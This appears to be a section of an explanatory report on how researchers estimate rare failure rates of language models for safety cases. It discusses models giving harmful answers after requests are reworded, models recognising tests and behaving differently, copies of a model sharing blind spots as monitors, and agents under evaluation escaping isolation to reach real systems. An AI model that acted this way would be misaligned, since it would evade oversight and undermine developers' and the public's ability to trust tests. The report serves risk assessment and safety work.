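In the comparison, both versions of importance sampling beat this extrapolation, which beat a simpler one that fitted a bell curve. The simpler one was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

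The ranking of methods depends partly on how their errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule penalises an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high. It also gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice.

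They tested the same three models again, using a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero, and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. They also tried a new method that approaches a rare event in stages. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine stages, each with a one in ten chance of being reached from the one before. The method searches activations instead of texts, so it doesn't have to find a triggering input either.

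When Parulekar and Liu penalised high and low estimates about equally, the new method generally performed best. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation performed best because it usually overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing a catastrophic risk may prefer a method that overestimates. That seems right, but the auditor would need to know that the method also overestimates the probability of the catastrophe in question. These experiments cannot show that, because they concern single tokens, which a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton say that the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or actions in the outside world.

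### Harmful answers from larger models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 openly harmful requests to five chat models trained to refuse them. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

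They estimated these probabilities with less sampling by altering a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then correcting for the change as in the example of the planted word. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They checked the method against counts from 10,000 samples, which are too few to reliably measure much smaller probabilities.

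In October 2026, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz published *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, which presents a method for estimating rare failure rates using the safety training itself. Their main example is a model that writes code for comparing secret passwords. The time an ordinary comparison takes can leak information about the password, so they trained the model to write a safer one. It typically made no mistakes in 2,000 tests, but they note that a count of zero does not establish the failure rate.

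They compared the model's word probabilities before and after the training and moved them in the opposite direction, past the original model, until the mistake became common. At 4.5 steps beyond the original model, 124 of 1,024 answers were wrong, or about 12%. From the probabilities of those wrong answers, they calculated how fast the failure rate changes per step, and extrapolated back to the trained model:

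failure rate after training ≈ amplified rate × exp(−slope × number of steps).

If each step back divided the rate by five, for instance, the 5.5 steps back to the trained model would reduce it from 12% to about one in 58,000.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues found by direct counting. Some of the failures were as rare as one in 100,000, and the method needed only about 1,000 checked answers, where counting can take hundreds of thousands. The researchers admit that extending a line this far would normally seem reckless. Nothing guarantees that the failure rate keeps changing at the same speed. They can say that it roughly did only because they could also count the failures directly.

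This check is not feasible for the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, because one failure in ten million billion uses is a hundred billion times rarer than the rarest failures in these tests. Testers must also be able to name the failure, recognise it in an answer and produce it many times. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous even during testing.

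### Forecasting from the worst requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast how dangerous the worst request in a large deployment would be, using a much smaller test. They did this without producing any of the failures.

Their method uses each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost always look safe to a tester who sends it once. But a test set contains many requests with different elicitation probabilities, and the highest probabilities follow a pattern.

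Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and draw a straight line through them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate record floods, gives some reason to expect a line. If the line holds, the logarithm of the highest probability expected among the requests shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the following invented example, that logarithm shrinks by a third each time.

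| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would very probably see no failure. But the forecast is that a million requests will include one that fails about once in every 15 times it is sent.

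Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of every possible harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for another method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

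These percentages understate how much the large errors matter for safety. Over the wider range, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

The forecasts also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of requests, since this would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. However, a line that bends beyond the range of the test would still look straight within it.

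Schwarzer and Niekum found such errors with real users' requests. They took prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

The forecast relies on two assumptions: the fitted line must stay straight beyond the range tested, and the test must include the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to help with something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about 100. A forecast based on a test without any of these prompts will be correct for the other prompts but will not account for the failures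 these cause.

One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the trend of its milder ones. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. This is promising because it is easier to make a safety case for a model that fails predictably than for one that fails slightly less often but without warning. But developers can train only on the kinds of input they have, so the model may still fail without warning on a kind they have never collected.

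### Which inputs, and who chooses them

Every estimate so far is a probability relative to some collection of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model will give an extremely long answer to prompts made by turning random numbers into tokens. The method needs no access to a model's internal workings, and as few as 200 prompts can be enough, so the study could include the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied substantially with the way the prompts were generated, and the paper presents them as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

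Wiesbrock proposes bringing tests closer to real use by having engineers write a catalogue of everything a system may encounter, with the probability of each item and the dependencies between items, and draw their tests from it. He works this out for a driverless train, whose catalogue includes weather, signals and people near the track. For a general-purpose model, the catalogue would have to include anything a person might type.

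Even a complete list of today's requests would not cover people who look for failures. Angell and colleagues used another AI model to reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer one request about spreading xenophobia harmfully was less than one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%, about 200,000 times higher. A user who found that wording and sent it ten times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

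Once somebody has found a request that makes a model fail, other people can copy it. Suppose a model fails on one random request in a billion and receives a billion requests a year. The developer might expect about one failure a year. If 100,000 people copy the failing request from a website and send it once each, and the model fails every time, the failure rate rises to one in 10,000, although neither the model nor the safeguards have changed.

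Jones and colleagues considered only people who do not adapt their requests to the model's answers, and they say they did not study changes in the kinds of request either. For deliberate misuse, measuring how much work it takes to find a request that succeeds seems more useful. If skilled testers can always break a model's safeguards within a week, its failure rate on random requests is hardly relevant. A safety case could instead estimate how many people have the skill, time and wish to do the same, though this estimate would also be a guess.

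### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

The effect on a failure estimate depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose that it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in use. If it recognises a share r of the tests at random, then

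measured failure rate = (1 − r) × failure rate in use.

If r is 20.6%, testers would measure 79% of the true rate. This error is small compared with the others in this field, and testers could correct it by dividing the measured rate by 0.794.

But recognition is unlikely to be random. Testers can copy everyday requests from real conversations, but they have to stage a chance to cause a catastrophe, which makes it easier to recognise. If the model recognises 99.9% of these staged scenes, its true failure rate in such situations is 1,000 times the measured one. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no information about how it would behave in a real situation, however many tests are run. An overall recognition rate of 20.6% is compatible with any of these cases. It may also be an undercount, since testers can only count the times when a model gives some sign of recognition.

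A model that behaves well in a test it recognises could be honest or deceptive, although recognising the test does not necessarily change its behaviour.

Wu and Hilton suggest a possible way around this. Testers could define a range of inputs broad enough to give every situation in real use at least a small probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic anywhere in that range. An estimate based on the model's activations would not require anyone to create a convincing scenario. Their extrapolation method is an early step towards this, but it has so far worked only for single tokens in models with at most four layers.

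### Copies of one model

Developers sometimes have copies of a model check each other's work. Whether this helps depends on how the model's failures are spread over requests. For example, two models might each miss one in 10,000 dangerous actions. The first has the same small chance of missing any dangerous action, while the second always misses one particular kind, which makes up one in 10,000 of all dangerous actions.

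| Number of copies checking | All miss the action, random failures | All miss the action, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

A test with one copy gives the same result for both models. To tell them apart, testers have to show a model each action many times and check whether it keeps failing on the same actions.

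The results of Angell and colleagues suggest that real models lie between these extremes. Some failures are random, since the same model can refuse a request thousands of times and then answer it. But some requests are hundreds of thousands of times more likely to succeed than others, and every copy of the model is vulnerable to the same ones. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of several copies therefore needs evidence that they fail on different requests. A checker from another company may help, but only to the extent that its training was different.

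### Catastrophes that nobody has listed

All these methods start with a failure that someone has described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main gap in AI risk analysis comes earlier, because nobody can list the catastrophes that need probabilities.

Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug may damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, how doctors detect it and roughly what it costs. She only has to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, analysts often do not know which failures to look for. They also tend to assume that future failures will be no worse than past ones, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

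The usual insurance model shows where the gap lies. Total losses over a period are the sum

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events are rare and independent of their size, the expected loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss. An analyst can't begin to estimate either without some idea of what an event would be.

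Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure for extending the list. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers receive a summary. The groups repeat this regularly to identify more catastrophes before they happen. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme requires them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack in Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner and wind direction.

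The writers and the underwriters should work independently, because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is likely to overestimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues also want the stories to describe causes and effects in detail, including what might have stopped the disaster. This gives underwriters more to examine, and they may find that a story needs several unlikely steps. The procedure can thus reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

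Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that this improves on relying only on past events. But the prices are still judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such numbers apply to underwriters too. An insurer that misprices car accidents loses money and corrects the price within a year or two, but it may not discover for decades that it has mispriced a catastrophe that has never happened.

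The procedure also doesn't show how much is still missing from the list. Ecologists solve a similar problem when they estimate a fish population by marking and releasing some fish, then checking how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose one team lists 50 kinds of catastrophe, another lists 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found half of the kinds on the second team's list, so it has probably found about half of all kinds, which puts the total at about 100. The two teams together have listed 70, so about 30 are missing.

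That estimate assumes that the teams think independently and that every kind of catastrophe is equally easy to imagine. Two teams who have read the same books will agree too often, which will make the estimate of what is missing too low. Catastrophes that no human would think of appear on neither list, so the estimate does not count them. A safety case can still use the comparison as a warning. If a new team keeps finding catastrophes that earlier teams overlooked, the list is still too incomplete to support a claim about all catastrophes.

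### The assumption of isolation

Many arguments about testing and control include the premise that a model under evaluation cannot reach anything outside its test environment. This premise proved false several times in the summer of 2026, when agents under evaluation reached real systems, most prominently those of Hugging Face in July. Any safety argument that relied on isolation in those evaluations was unsound, however good its other evidence was.

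These incidents are useful evidence about argument error, the part of a risk that comes from possible flaws in the safety argument. Suppose a reviewer was 90% confident that isolation would fail in only one evaluation programme in 1,000, and 10% confident that it would fail in one in ten. If it then fails in the first programme she follows, by Bayes' theorem she should be 92% confident in the higher rate. She can't keep using one in 1,000 as the chance that a safety argument is flawed, at least when the argument relies on isolation alone.

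A developer may want to keep the risk of catastrophe below one in ten million. If the chance that its safety argument is flawed rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe given a flaw falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The developer can add protections that still work when isolation fails, but must then show that they do not depend on the same mistake.

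The incidents cannot be used to estimate the rate of catastrophe. Even estimating how often isolation fails would require the total number of evaluations and the number of escapes, including any that nobody noticed. Companies also changed their precautions afterwards, and their next models will have different abilities, so a rate from last summer may not apply to future tests.

The chance that a failure of isolation leads to a catastrophe is even less certain. None of the incidents killed tens of thousands of people, but this is very weak evidence that such failures do not usually lead to a catastrophe. After one incident without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that such an incident becomes catastrophic is 95%. After five, it is still 45%. Bringing the bound below 10% would take about 30 incidents without a catastrophe, and each incident would risk causing one.
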